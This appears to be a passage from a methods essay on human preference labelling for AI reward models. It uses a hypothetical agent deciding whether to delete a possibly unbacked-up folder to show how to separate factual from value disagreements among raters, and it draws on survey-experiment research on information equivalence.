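Someone has to certify the facts, and whoever does so gains influence over the labels. A company that picks the facts itself and then presents the result as the public's view commits what Coyne calls misattribution, because responsibility appears to pass to the raters while the company keeps much of the control. Having outsiders check the facts can reduce this problem. For the November 2025 forum, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Six companies took part, so the procedure is practical at least on that scale. Meta was one of them, and its own summary, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, reports similar findings. Vetting thousands of scenarios separately would be too slow, but many scenarios can share one fact, such as a backup rate.

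Leaving the facts out is not neutral either, because whoever happens to be rating will still be influenced by their own view of the backup rate. Kazeev and Phan say much the same about aligning AI to aggregate preferences, which in practice means the preferences of the people the annotation budget happened to cover.

A representative sample may still reject the certifier, and raters' moral views can influence which facts they accept. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. Participants rated different decision-makers on a seven-point scale, assuming that they themselves disagreed with the decision.

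| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Representative jury of 30 who pass a knowledge test and discuss | 4.21 |
| Three subject experts, no discussion | 4.17 |
| Representative jury of three, no test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

People rated the head of the company as no more legitimate than a coin flip, which is a strong argument against letting an AI developer certify disputed facts alone. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the reverse, so no single certifier will satisfy everyone. A developer could ask experts to draft the facts and a large lay jury to review them. However, the study was about hypothetical juries and social media posts, and it measured how legitimate people find a decision-maker, not how often the decision-maker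 is right.

If some raters still reject the facts, removing them may be reasonable when the project wants expert evidence. But if the panel's authority depends on being representative, removing them would undermine it. It is better to keep those members and record what they believe, so that the project can account for their different beliefs when it combines the labels.

Another objection is that informed preferences are hypothetical. Harsanyi himself calls them "theoretical constructs" that nobody can observe directly, and a developer who claims to know what raters would want if they knew more could justify almost anything. But the labels raters actually give can be unreliable too. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

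Researchers can also approximate an informed preference by informing people and asking them again. In deliberative polling, a sample of the public reads balanced materials, questions experts and talks in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a US deliberative poll from October 2025, with 202 participants nationwide and control groups. In an earlier forum with Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that some opinions changed while others persisted despite all the counterarguments. Deliberation combines information with discussion, so a change of mind may be partly due to the other participants.

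A labelling project can assume much less than Harsanyi does. Its raters need to know only the few facts on which the choice depends, rather than everything, and the developer can tell them those facts.

The hardest objection to answer is that some apparent facts contain value judgments. For example, two raters can both put the chance that a folder has no backup at 0.08 but disagree about whether deleting it is safe, because one would accept a risk of up to 0.10 and the other only 0.03. A developer who writes in the scenario description that deleting is safe has chosen the acceptable level of risk for them. "Harmful" and "risky" have the same problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) takes from Wittgenstein the point that two people who use a word like "harm" or "fairness" may not mean the same thing by it.

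Replacing "safe" with "there is an 8% chance that no backup exists" fixes the wording of a description but doesn't settle which facts to include. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that disagreements about values are partly about which facts matter. A description that gives the backup rate but omits the user's complaints about interruptions may be accurate and still favor asking. The best remedy is probably to let people who prefer each response suggest facts to include.

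### Sorting disputed claims

Before a project states a disputed claim as a fact, it can sort the claim with two questions.

The first question is whether two people who agreed about everything an observer could check might still reasonably disagree about the claim. If so, the claim is value-laden, and the project should separate out any part that an observer could check and leave the rest to the raters. The second question is whether good evidence already answers the checkable part, whatever the raters think. If it does, that part is settled, and if not, it is uncertain.

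| Claim | Category | Reason | What to tell raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking damages health | Settled | Strong evidence answers it | State it as a fact |
| This folder has no backup | Uncertain | An observer could check, but the agent has not | Give a probability and its source |
| Deleting without asking is too risky | Value-laden | People who accept the same probability can disagree | Give the probability and let raters judge the risk |

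Kazeev and Phan use a similar criterion. They leave a question to people's values if no external benchmark makes one side "straightforwardly correct" and neither side requires the AI model to be inaccurate, dishonest, incompetent or unlawful. The second question above is still necessary, because one side can be correct before anyone knows which side it is. This is true of the missing backup and of many claims about the future, which Harsanyi thought were the most important source of moral and political disagreement among people of goodwill.

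Claims should be sorted individually, not by topic. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is settled, but Coyne assigns to authority the question of whether an AI model should name the winner or decline to take a stance, because that question concerns democratic legitimacy. A claim can also mention values without being value-laden. "Most users find this question annoying" is about people's attitudes, but a survey could test it.

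The number of raters who dispute a claim is a poor guide to whether it is a settled fact, scientifically uncertain, or a value judgment. Substantial minorities in wealthy democracies reject evolution or the safety of vaccines, but their disagreement does not make either one scientifically uncertain. A claim can also be a value judgment even if every rater agrees with it.

If a project treats a value judgment as a settled fact, it makes the raters' decision for them, and they may never notice, while treating a settled fact as uncertain lets misconceptions affect the labels again. One precaution is to have two people who favor different responses decide separately whether each claim is settled, and to state it as a fact only if both say it is. Where they disagree, the project can still give raters the evidence without stating a conclusion.

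## Finding out whether a disagreement is factual

Sorting claims helps only if the developer knows which claim the raters dispute, and the developer can't tell that from a 60/40 split. Several checks can help. The cheapest use labels the project already has. The most expensive is an experiment with hundreds of raters, which makes sense only for a fact that affects many scenarios, such as a backup rate.

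### Screening for contested pairs

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the developer can't see which pairs are contested. One way to try to predict this is with a reward model that gives each response a spread of possible scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' method does. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reward models rank a random strongly contested pair as more contested than a random pair on which raters agree. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and models with a spread scored between 0.55 and 0.65. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a design whose score distributions can have several peaks, which appear more often on examples where people disagree strongly.

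Even a perfect detector of this kind could not identify the cause of a disagreement, because the first two versions of the folder example would give it the same text and the same labels. It would also miss the spurious unanimity in the third version, so a developer who uses screening to pick pairs for closer study should add a random sample of unanimous pairs.

Knowing who disagrees doesn't help much either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* mentions DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. But groups can differ in their beliefs as well as their values. If older raters more often chose to ask about the folder, they might care more about old files, or they might own computers that make no automatic copies.

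### Reading raters' reasons

Zhang and colleagues also produced the best-known list of reasons why raters disagree. They used two datasets of roughly 10,000 pairs each. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. Not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of them then tested the categories by coding 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was only moderate.

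| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% |
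| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from things like underspecified tasks and response style, and reflect individual taste more than rater error.

None of the ten categories is for raters who believe different things about the situation. The folder example would probably count as an underspecified task, because the text doesn't mention backups. Other factual disagreements could fall under almost any category. If raters disagree about whether a response's claim is true, the pair belongs under errors, and if they disagree about whether some advice would hurt anyone, it belongs under safety. Disagreements about complexity can also depend on a fact. In one example, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's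 cat" and asks for an explanation, and the better response depends partly on how much physics the user knows. So we can't use the table to estimate how common factual disagreement is. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text, without asking the raters.

A project can ask its own raters to write a sentence explaining each choice. To sort these sentences, it could borrow a scheme from Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, who used AI models to extract arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews. They divide premises into five types, which are easy to illustrate with the folder:

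| Type of premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Current fact | "This computer backs itself up." |
| Forecast | "The user won't need these files again." |
| Cause | "Deleting the folder will also delete the synced copy." |
| Definition | "Moving a folder to the trash isn't deleting it." |
| Evaluation | "An interruption is worse than a small risk." |

They also separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root were resolved. Two raters may disagree about whether the agent was careless only because they disagree about the backup, in which case only the disagreement about the backup needs to be resolved.

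People tend to leave out their values when they give reasons. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers on podcasts left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, but only 9.1% of their factual ones. A rater who writes one sentence will probably leave out more than a podcast guest who has hours to talk. Someone who writes "most people have cloud backups" may also hate interruptions but not think it worth mentioning. Counting only the stated reasons will therefore tend to find too many factual disagreements.

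The same reason can also lead to different labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied explanations from people who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two people could both point out that the text didn't mention something, yet one would label the sentences neutral and the other contradictory. Raters also differed in how often they made inferences from background knowledge. One did so in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. In the folder example, "the text doesn't mention a backup" could be a reason to ask the user or to assume that this is an ordinary computer with ordinary backups. A rater's explanation is useful only if it includes what the rater took to be true.

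People can also explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 raters compared AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the rater's choice for the other response before asking about it. Some raters failed to notice and justified the response they had rejected. Others reported nothing wrong but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations still contained some information about that choice. Written reasons are an easy way to find out which facts might matter, but a project needs another test before acting on those reasons.

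### Asking for the probability

Once a fact looks relevant, the developer can ask each rater how likely they think it is to be true. Raters will probably find it easier to answer "Out of 100 folders like this, how many would have no other copy?" than a question about a probability of 0.05. In the first version of the folder example, sixty raters would say 5 and forty would say 30. In the second, everyone would say 30.

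If raters who chose differently give the same probability, and answer honestly, a disagreement about that fact didn't cause the split. If they give different probabilities, the disagreement might have caused it, but other reasons are possible. For example, a rater who puts the chance at 30% may have chosen to ask because they think an agent should never delete a user's files without permission. In that case, they would have made the same choice at 1%.

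Asking raters for the probability before they choose draws their attention to backups. Raters who would never have thought of backups may then choose differently, so their labels no longer resemble those in the rest of the dataset. If the question comes after the label, raters may pick a number that makes their choice look sensible, and the experiment with swapped choices suggests this is a real risk.

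For labels that will go into training, it is safer to ask raters for their probabilities after they choose, because a later question can't affect the label. Raters may then give probabilities that justify their choices, so the developer can check for this by asking a small separate group before they choose. If the two groups choose differently, the question itself affects labels. If the probabilities fit the labels much more closely in the group asked afterward, some of those raters are probably justifying their choices.

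When the developer can check the answer, it can also reward accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error from the previous section. Suppose a rater believes the chance is 0.05 but is tempted to report 0.30 to justify asking. By the rater's own belief, the expected score for the honest answer is

$$0.05 \times 0.95^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0475$$

and for the exaggerated one it is

$$0.05 \times 0.70^2 + 0.95 \times 0.30^2 = 0.11$$

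A lower score is better, so annotators do best by answering honestly. This requires real folders whose backups someone can look up, so it doesn't help with an invented scenario.

Even honest answers are imprecise. Many people would round "unlikely" to 5% or 10%, and in the first version a rater's choice depends entirely on whether their estimate is above or below 10%. Some rounding would hide a difference between 8% and 12%, but not one between 5% and 30%.

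### Asking for the switching point

A second number, the rater's switching point, can help separate the rater's belief from everything else that affects the choice. It is the probability of a missing backup at which asking first and deleting have the same expected loss. This equals c/L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from deleting an only copy. The switching point depends on how the rater weighs these two losses and doesn't change when the rater learns more about backups. A developer could ask, "How likely would a missing backup have to be before you wanted the agent to ask first?"

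| Version | Raters | Believed p | c | L | Switching point | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | Delete |
| First | 40 | 0.30 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | Ask |
| Second | 60 | 0.30 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | Delete |
| Second | 40 | 0.30 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | Ask |
| Third | 50 | 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | Delete |
| Third | 50 | 0.45 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | Delete |

The first two versions have identical labels, but we can now easily tell them apart. In the first, raters differ only in p, so the disagreement is factual. In the second, they differ only in their switching points. In the third, raters differ in both, even though their labels are unanimous. If those raters learned that the real probability was 0.25, the first fifty would change to asking, the others would still delete, and the vote would be evenly split.

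Raters who hold the same belief about the backup rate disagree only if the rate they believe lies between their switching points. If a developer knows that the true rate is well outside that range, then even without running an experiment, they can expect the raters to agree once everyone knows the rate.

People probably can't state a switching point accurately when asked directly. They rarely have to think of one, and numerical answers don't always match choices even on a more familiar task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged AI responses both by rating each one from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and the match rises to 88% if a tie counts as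 compatible with preferring either response. Two different students choosing directly between the same responses agreed 59% of the time, close to the 60% match between a student's own ratings and choices.

It may therefore be better to infer the switching point from choices. The developer shows raters the scenario with a 20% chance of no backup and asks for a label. Raters who choose to ask see it again with a 5% chance, and those who choose to delete see it again with a 60% chance. The two labels place each rater's switching point in one of four ranges: below 5%, 5–20%, 20–60% or above 60%. These ranges separate the two groups in the second version, whose switching points are 10% and 40%, and the two groups in the third.

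With more steps, this method also exposes raters who ignore the probability. A rater who chooses deleting at 20% but asking at 5% was careless or had something else in mind. One who chooses asking even at a tiny probability may believe that the agent always needs permission, in which case more information about backups won't change their label.

Different switching points still don't prove that raters have different values. How bad a rater considers an interruption depends partly on how long they expect the user to take to reply, and how bad they consider a deletion depends on what they think is in the folder. The sixty raters in the second version might put an interruption at 40 because they picture the user asleep and the job stalled until morning. These are also factual beliefs, though not about backups. A developer who finds different switching points should ask what raters were imagining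 before concluding that their values differ.

### Showing half the raters the fact

All the questions so far rely on what raters report about themselves. The developer can avoid this by running an experiment that randomly divides the raters into two groups, shows one group the disputed fact, and compares the two groups' labels. Economists often use this design, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) is a guide to it, with advice on measuring beliefs and on participants who try to give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

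A dozen raters in each group would be enough to notice the effect in the first version of the folder example, where learning the true backup rate changes sixty raters' minds, but there would be no effect in the second version.

Real effects are likely to be much smaller, because some raters won't read the sentence carefully and others won't believe it. If only ten of the sixty change their minds, the vote moves from 60% to 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none. Those two choices give the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of raters per group:

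$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5\right]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

Allowing for a few unusable answers, a developer needs about 390 raters per group, or 780 in total. Detecting a shift from 60% to 30% would take only about 40 per group, while detecting one from 60% to 55% would take more than 1,500. Testing many scenarios that share the same fact requires fewer people, but not proportionally fewer, because several labels from one person carry less information than the same number from different people.

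The other group should also read an extra sentence of similar length, such as the date the folder was created. Otherwise a shift might mean only that any added detail makes people more cautious. Raters may also take a sentence about missing backups as a hint that the developer wants the agent to ask. A fact that makes deleting look safer can test this. If raters move toward deleting when told that only 2% of such folders have no backup, they are probably responding to the number.

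If the labels shift, the fact matters to at least some raters. Any remaining disagreement may come from different values, a dispute over another fact, or raters who did not accept the first one.

If the informed group's labels don't shift, the raters may disagree about values, or they may have ignored or rejected the fact. Participants in moral-dilemma experiments sometimes doubt the facts they are supposed to assume, and raters may too. The developer can check by asking all the raters for the probability at the end. If the informed group still says 5%, the experiment hasn't tested how they would label if they believed 30%. The developer may also have picked the wrong fact, for example if the raters actually disagree about whether the user still needs the files.

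Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose 100 raters fall into four groups, and the developer tells them that 20% of such folders have no backup.

| Raters | Original belief | Switching point | Original label | Label at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Delete | Ask |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Delete | Delete |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Ask | Delete |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Ask | Ask |

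The vote for deleting is 60% both before and after, although 60 of the 100 raters have changed their labels. Adding more raters would not reveal this in the average. Detecting these changes requires asking all raters for their probability at the start, then comparing the two groups separately among people with low and high estimates. Among those who began at 0.05, the informed group votes to delete less often, and among those who began at 0.30 or 0.50, it votes to delete more often. As before, an opening question about backups may itself affect the labels, but it affects both groups equally, so the comparison remains fair.

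### Checking that there is a stable preference

Before attributing a disagreement to facts or values, the developer should check that the raters would give the same labels again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect any settled view. They cite decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

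The researchers looked for signs of this in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, which contains people's scores for AI responses, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these came from people with no real preference. For example, one rater scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 cases looked like opinions formed on the spot, four like misreadings, and only one like a genuine view that hadn't settled yet. Because the 44 cases were selected for having scores that differed, they don't show how often scores change in general.

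In PluriHarms, 100 raters judged how harmful prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

To see whether this affects pooled labels, the researchers measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.19 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap between the halves as a shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

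They also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. The figure of 18.6% of verdicts flipping when they filtered out inconsistent raters comes from these simulations. In their detailed results, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. So the choice of raters clearly affects the verdict, but a flip isn't evidence that the original verdict was wrong. The measure of consistency is also open to question, because a rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

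Repeating items is a more direct check, and cheap enough to run from the start of a project. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Developers can't avoid this cost by screening raters in advance, because neither demographics nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. The repeats should keep the original format, because the students' answers changed so much when the format changed.

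A rater can give the same label every time and still be mistaken. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates lasting differences between raters from the variation in one rater's answers over time. One of its examples is the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of broken bones. Asked twice, a rater with medical knowledge marks the claim true both times, and one without marks it false both times, so both raters are perfectly reliable. Similarly, all 100 raters in the first version of the folder example could repeat their labels indefinitely without anyone learning that they disagree about backups.

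A rater with a real preference can still give unstable labels. Someone with a firm switching point of 0.10 might guess 0.08 one day and choose to delete, then guess 0.12 the next day and choose to ask. Their values haven't changed, and stating the backup rate in the scenario would probably make the label stable. The developer can find such raters by asking for the probability each time an item comes up again.

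## Writing a standard scenario description

If raters disagree because they are guessing about backups, the developer can add the missing facts to the scenario. A standard scenario description states the facts the choice depends on, in the same words for every rater.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea on questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on who is asking. Evaluators compared pairs of AI responses. Some saw only the question, and others also saw details about the user, such as whether they had high blood pressure. With the details, people agreed with each other about 3–5 percentage points more often, and AI judges 3–10 points more often. The details sometimes changed which of two AI models won overall. The gain for people is modest, and the details may not explain all of it, because the people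 who saw them also had to check both responses against each detail before choosing. Many details were preferences about things like length and tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much facts alone would help.

### From a list of facts to a fixed text

A developer can write a standard description in six steps:

1. List the facts on which the choice might turn.
2. Keep those that could move a rater across their switching point.
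3. Find a source for each.
4. Choose how to state it.
5. Pilot the text on a small group of raters.
6. Freeze the wording, and record its version with every label.

The reasons raters gave for earlier labels are a good start for the list, and AI models can suggest more. Malaviya and colleagues had AI models propose follow-up questions about each query, with possible answers, and kept only the questions that three models all considered important. People who checked a sample judged, by majority vote, that about 76% of the questions were important, so someone still has to prune such a list.

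The second step keeps the description short. Suppose the developer plans to state that 30% of such folders have no backup, and wonders whether to add how quickly the user replies. Raters who imagine a quick reply might rate the harm of asking at 5, and those who imagine a slower one might rate it at 20. If they rate the harm of losing an only copy at 100, their switching points run from 0.05 to 0.20. All of these are below 0.30, so every rater would choose to ask, and the developer can leave out the reply time. But if some raters imagine the job stalling until morning and rate the harm of asking at 40, their switching point is 0.40. They would choose not to ask, so the developer should include the reply time. The developer should repeat this check whenever a stated number changes.

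Whoever looks for a source for the backup rate must decide which folders to count. Perhaps 30% of all large old folders have no backup, but only 8% of those on office computers lack one. In the first version of the example, where everyone's switching point is 0.10, every rater would favor asking at 30% and deleting at 8%. The best figure usually comes from the narrowest group that the agent could recognize and that has enough records. If a figure is disputed, someone other than the developer should also certify it.

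In the pilot, the developer should ask raters why each fact mattered to them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people discussed which of two patients should receive a kidney. Most thought that a patient's time on the waiting list mattered, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some took it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve whoever had waited longest. Urgency and suffering are further facts that a description could state directly, but the developer should leave questions of value, such as fairness, to the raters. Six of the 20 were unsure about their judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their choice. The developer can use the pilot to find out what information they would need.

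Freezing the text before the main round stops the developer from rewording it until they get the labels they want. It also keeps labels comparable. If the backup rate later falls to 8%, the developer should collect new labels under a new version number, because annotators based the old ones on a different rate. The responses should also come from a model that has seen the final text. Otherwise response B might ask the user for information that is already in the description.

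For the folder, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

> An AI agent working on a user's computer must free disk space and finds a large old folder. Deleting it is permanent. On similar computers, 30% of such folders have no backup, and the agent can't check whether this one has a backup. If it asks, the user will reply within the hour, and the work will wait until then.

Without the remark that the agent can't check, some raters would reasonably want it to look for a backup first, which neither response does.

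### Three ways to state an uncertain fact

The developer could state as fact that there is no backup, give the probability that there is none, or have raters label two scenarios, one with a backup and one without.

A statement that presents the fact as certain is the easiest to understand. When told "This folder has no backup," every rater in the first version chooses asking. But if the agent can't know this, the raters are judging a situation it will never be in. They would make the same choice whether 30% or 2% of such folders lacked a backup, so the label doesn't help determine what the agent should do when it doesn't know. Stating the fact as certain suits an agent that will know it, for example from reading the backup log.

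Two scenarios also spare raters from thinking about probabilities, and they cover both possibilities. In the first version of the example the labels are unanimous in each scenario. Unfortunately, they are also unanimous in the other two versions, where raters have different values:

| Version | Switching points | "A backup exists" | "No backup exists" | "30% have no backup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
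| First | 0.10 for all 100 | 100 delete | 100 ask | 100 ask |
| Second | 0.40 for 60, 0.10 for 40 | 100 delete | 100 ask | 60 delete, 40 ask |
| Third | 0.10 for 50, 0.50 for 50 | 100 delete | 100 ask | 50 delete, 50 ask |

The two-scenario labels therefore can't tell the agent what to do at p = 0.30. A rater's overall preference at that rate is the average of their preferences in the two scenarios, weighted by probability. Let Δ be the advantage of deleting over asking. A rater from the first version gains 10 by deleting if a backup exists and loses 90 if it doesn't, so

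$$\Delta = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-90) = -20$$

and they should choose asking. For one of the sixty raters in the second version who hate interruptions, the gain is 40 and the loss is 60:

$$\Delta = 0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times (-60) = 10$$

This rater should choose deleting. Both raters gave the same two labels, because a label records only whether each number is positive or negative. To get the missing information, the developer can collect switching points or ask for a label at 30%.

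If the agent won't know whether a backup exists, it is usually best for the description to state the probability that one does, because that matches what the agent knows. The two versions that state for certain that a backup does or doesn't exist are useful for catching raters who misread the text or who would choose asking however likely a backup is.

### How one stated fact changes beliefs about others

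Telling raters about backups can also change what they believe about things the text doesn't mention. Survey researchers have the same problem when they describe an invented situation, change one detail and compare the answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, use the term information equivalence for the condition that changing one detail leaves readers' beliefs about the other background details unchanged. If Z is the version of the text that a person reads, and B is what that person believes about the background, then information equivalence requires

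$$B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)$$

for every person. If this fails, a difference in answers may come from the background beliefs instead of the detail that the researcher meant to test. Random assignment doesn't help, since the text itself changes those beliefs. In their review of scenario-based survey experiments, only 14% showed any awareness of the problem.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey first described their main experiment in a 2015 draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments*. They recruited about 3,000 Americans online in July 2015. Each person read about a country that was about to build its first nuclear bomb, then said whether the United States should attack its nuclear sites. Half the texts described the country as a democracy and half as a non-democracy.

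To find out what else readers inferred, the researchers added ten placebo questions about features of the country that should be the same in both texts. They chose most of these from data on 114 characteristics of real countries, picking the ones that differed most between democracies and other countries. They also asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that readers would be less likely to report consequences of its present government.

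The researchers compared three designs:

| Design | What the text added | Differences in background beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | Present on all ten questions |
| Controlled details | Alliance with the US, trade with the US, military strength | Smaller for alliance, trade, joint military exercises and investment in the US, and gone for military spending, but still large for region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
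| Chance event | An assassination attempt that the president happened to survive or not | Smallest overall, and detectable only for region, religion and race |

In the basic design, people who read that the country was a democracy thought it was richer and more likely to be mostly Christian and white and a US ally. These guesses are reasonable because real democracies tend to have these features. Stating some details reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but seldom removed them. The chance event worked better because readers could infer nothing about the country's religion or wealth from whether a bullet hit the president's shoulder or head.

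The researchers also told a random half of the readers that the situation was general and not about any country in the news. This made no noticeable difference, so telling raters not to read anything into the text is unlikely to work.

People were less willing to attack a democracy in all three designs, so the usual conclusion held. But the rest of the scenario also changed what they took "democracy" to mean. Readers of the basic text rated the country described as a democracy at only 3.3 on average, on a scale from −10 to 10 where the researchers counted 6 to 9 as democratic. Apparently they were picturing the kind of country that builds nuclear weapons against American wishes.

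Dafoe and colleagues report similar patterns in other studies. In one, readers assumed that a company offering subsidized childcare was also more generous in other ways than a company that didn't offer it. In another version, everyone read that the company gave out childcare places by lottery, and only the result differed. This reduced the differences in belief but didn't remove them, perhaps because the text didn't give the odds. Someone who won could infer that the company had many places, and someone who lost could infer that the lottery was a publicity stunt.

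Adding a detail can even strengthen an unintended inference. Setting the nuclear story in the Middle East seems to remove confusion about region, but it would lead readers to infer more about religion from the word "democracy", because being a democracy and being mostly Muslim are more strongly linked there than in the world as a whole.

### The same designs for preference labels

Suppose home and office computers hold equal numbers of folders, and 40% of the home folders and 20% of the office folders have no backup. A rater who knows this and reads "this folder has no backup" should conclude that the folder has a 0.20/0.30, or 67%, chance of being on a home computer. If the text instead says "this folder has a backup", the chance is 0.30/0.70, or 43%. If raters think office files matter more, the folder without a backup will therefore seem less important to them than the folder with one.

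The wording of a probability can have the same effect. "Users leave 30% of such folders out of their backups" suggests that the users didn't think those folders were worth copying. A rater might then put the loss of an only copy at 30 instead of 100, which lowers the expected loss from deleting to 9 and makes deleting better than asking. "A software fault left 30% of such folders out of the backups" suggests nothing about how important the files are, so the expected loss stays at 30 and the rater prefers asking.

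A controlled-details version of the scenario would state that this is an office computer and that the user last opened the folder three years ago. This settles those two facts for raters, but they will still guess about the rest.

In a chance-event version, the computer was making its first backup, copying folders in random order, when a power cut stopped it at 70%. The text can end in any of the three ways discussed above: the folder was copied before the power cut, it wasn't, or the agent can't tell. Because the order was random, a missing backup is no evidence of a careless user or an unimportant folder. The text also gives the odds that the folder was copied, whereas the childcare lottery gave no odds.

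The drawback is that the labels then apply to computers that have just had a power cut, and raters may worry that the disk is damaged. Dafoe and colleagues also worried that readers might sympathize with a president who survived a shooting, so they wrote a second story in which the target was a dictator and a successful assassination led to democracy. The results were similar. A developer can likewise write a second scenario with a different accident, such as one in which a technician had time to copy only a random 70% of the folders before a repair.

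Placebo questions are easy to adapt. After labelling, raters could answer questions such as "How likely is it that this is an office computer?" and "How important were these files when the user created them?" A question about how upset the user would be to lose the folder wouldn't work, because having a backup affects how upset they would be. With about 63 raters per text, a developer has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the average answers.

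Information equivalence matters most when a developer compares labels from two texts, as in the experiment that shows a fact to only half the raters. When a project uses only one text, the main concern is how much raters' answers vary. If they all assume the computer is in an office, and it usually is, the assumption does no harm. If half assume an office and half a home, and this affects their choices, the description needs another fact.

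Raters' inferences can also be correct. If people do skip backups for folders they care less about, a developer who wants to know what to do about real folders without backups may want raters to make that inference. The 2015 draft separates the effect of a fact from the effect of describing something a certain way, and a project should decide which it needs.

### Giving the reward model the same text

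A stated fact helps the reward model only if it is also included in the model's input. Otherwise it becomes hidden context, as the raters' own guesses about backups were.

Suppose a project collects 1,000 labels on the folder, 700 with the text "a backup exists" and 300 with "no backup exists", matching the real rate. Every rater chooses deleting in the first case and asking in the second. If the reward model is trained with only the original prompt, without the added text, 70% of its labels favor deleting, and its target gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of deleting. But in the first version of the example, every rater would choose asking when a backup exists 70% of the time, so the reward model ranks the two actions wrongly even though the raters agreed unanimously under each description.

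Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show how this kind of error arises. In their setup z is a possible context, such as "no backup exists", p(z) is its probability, and Δ(z) is the advantage of one response over the other in that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. The model's error about the overall advantage Δ is then limited by

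$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta(z) - \hat\Delta(z)| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta(z)|\,|p(z) - \hat p(z)|$$

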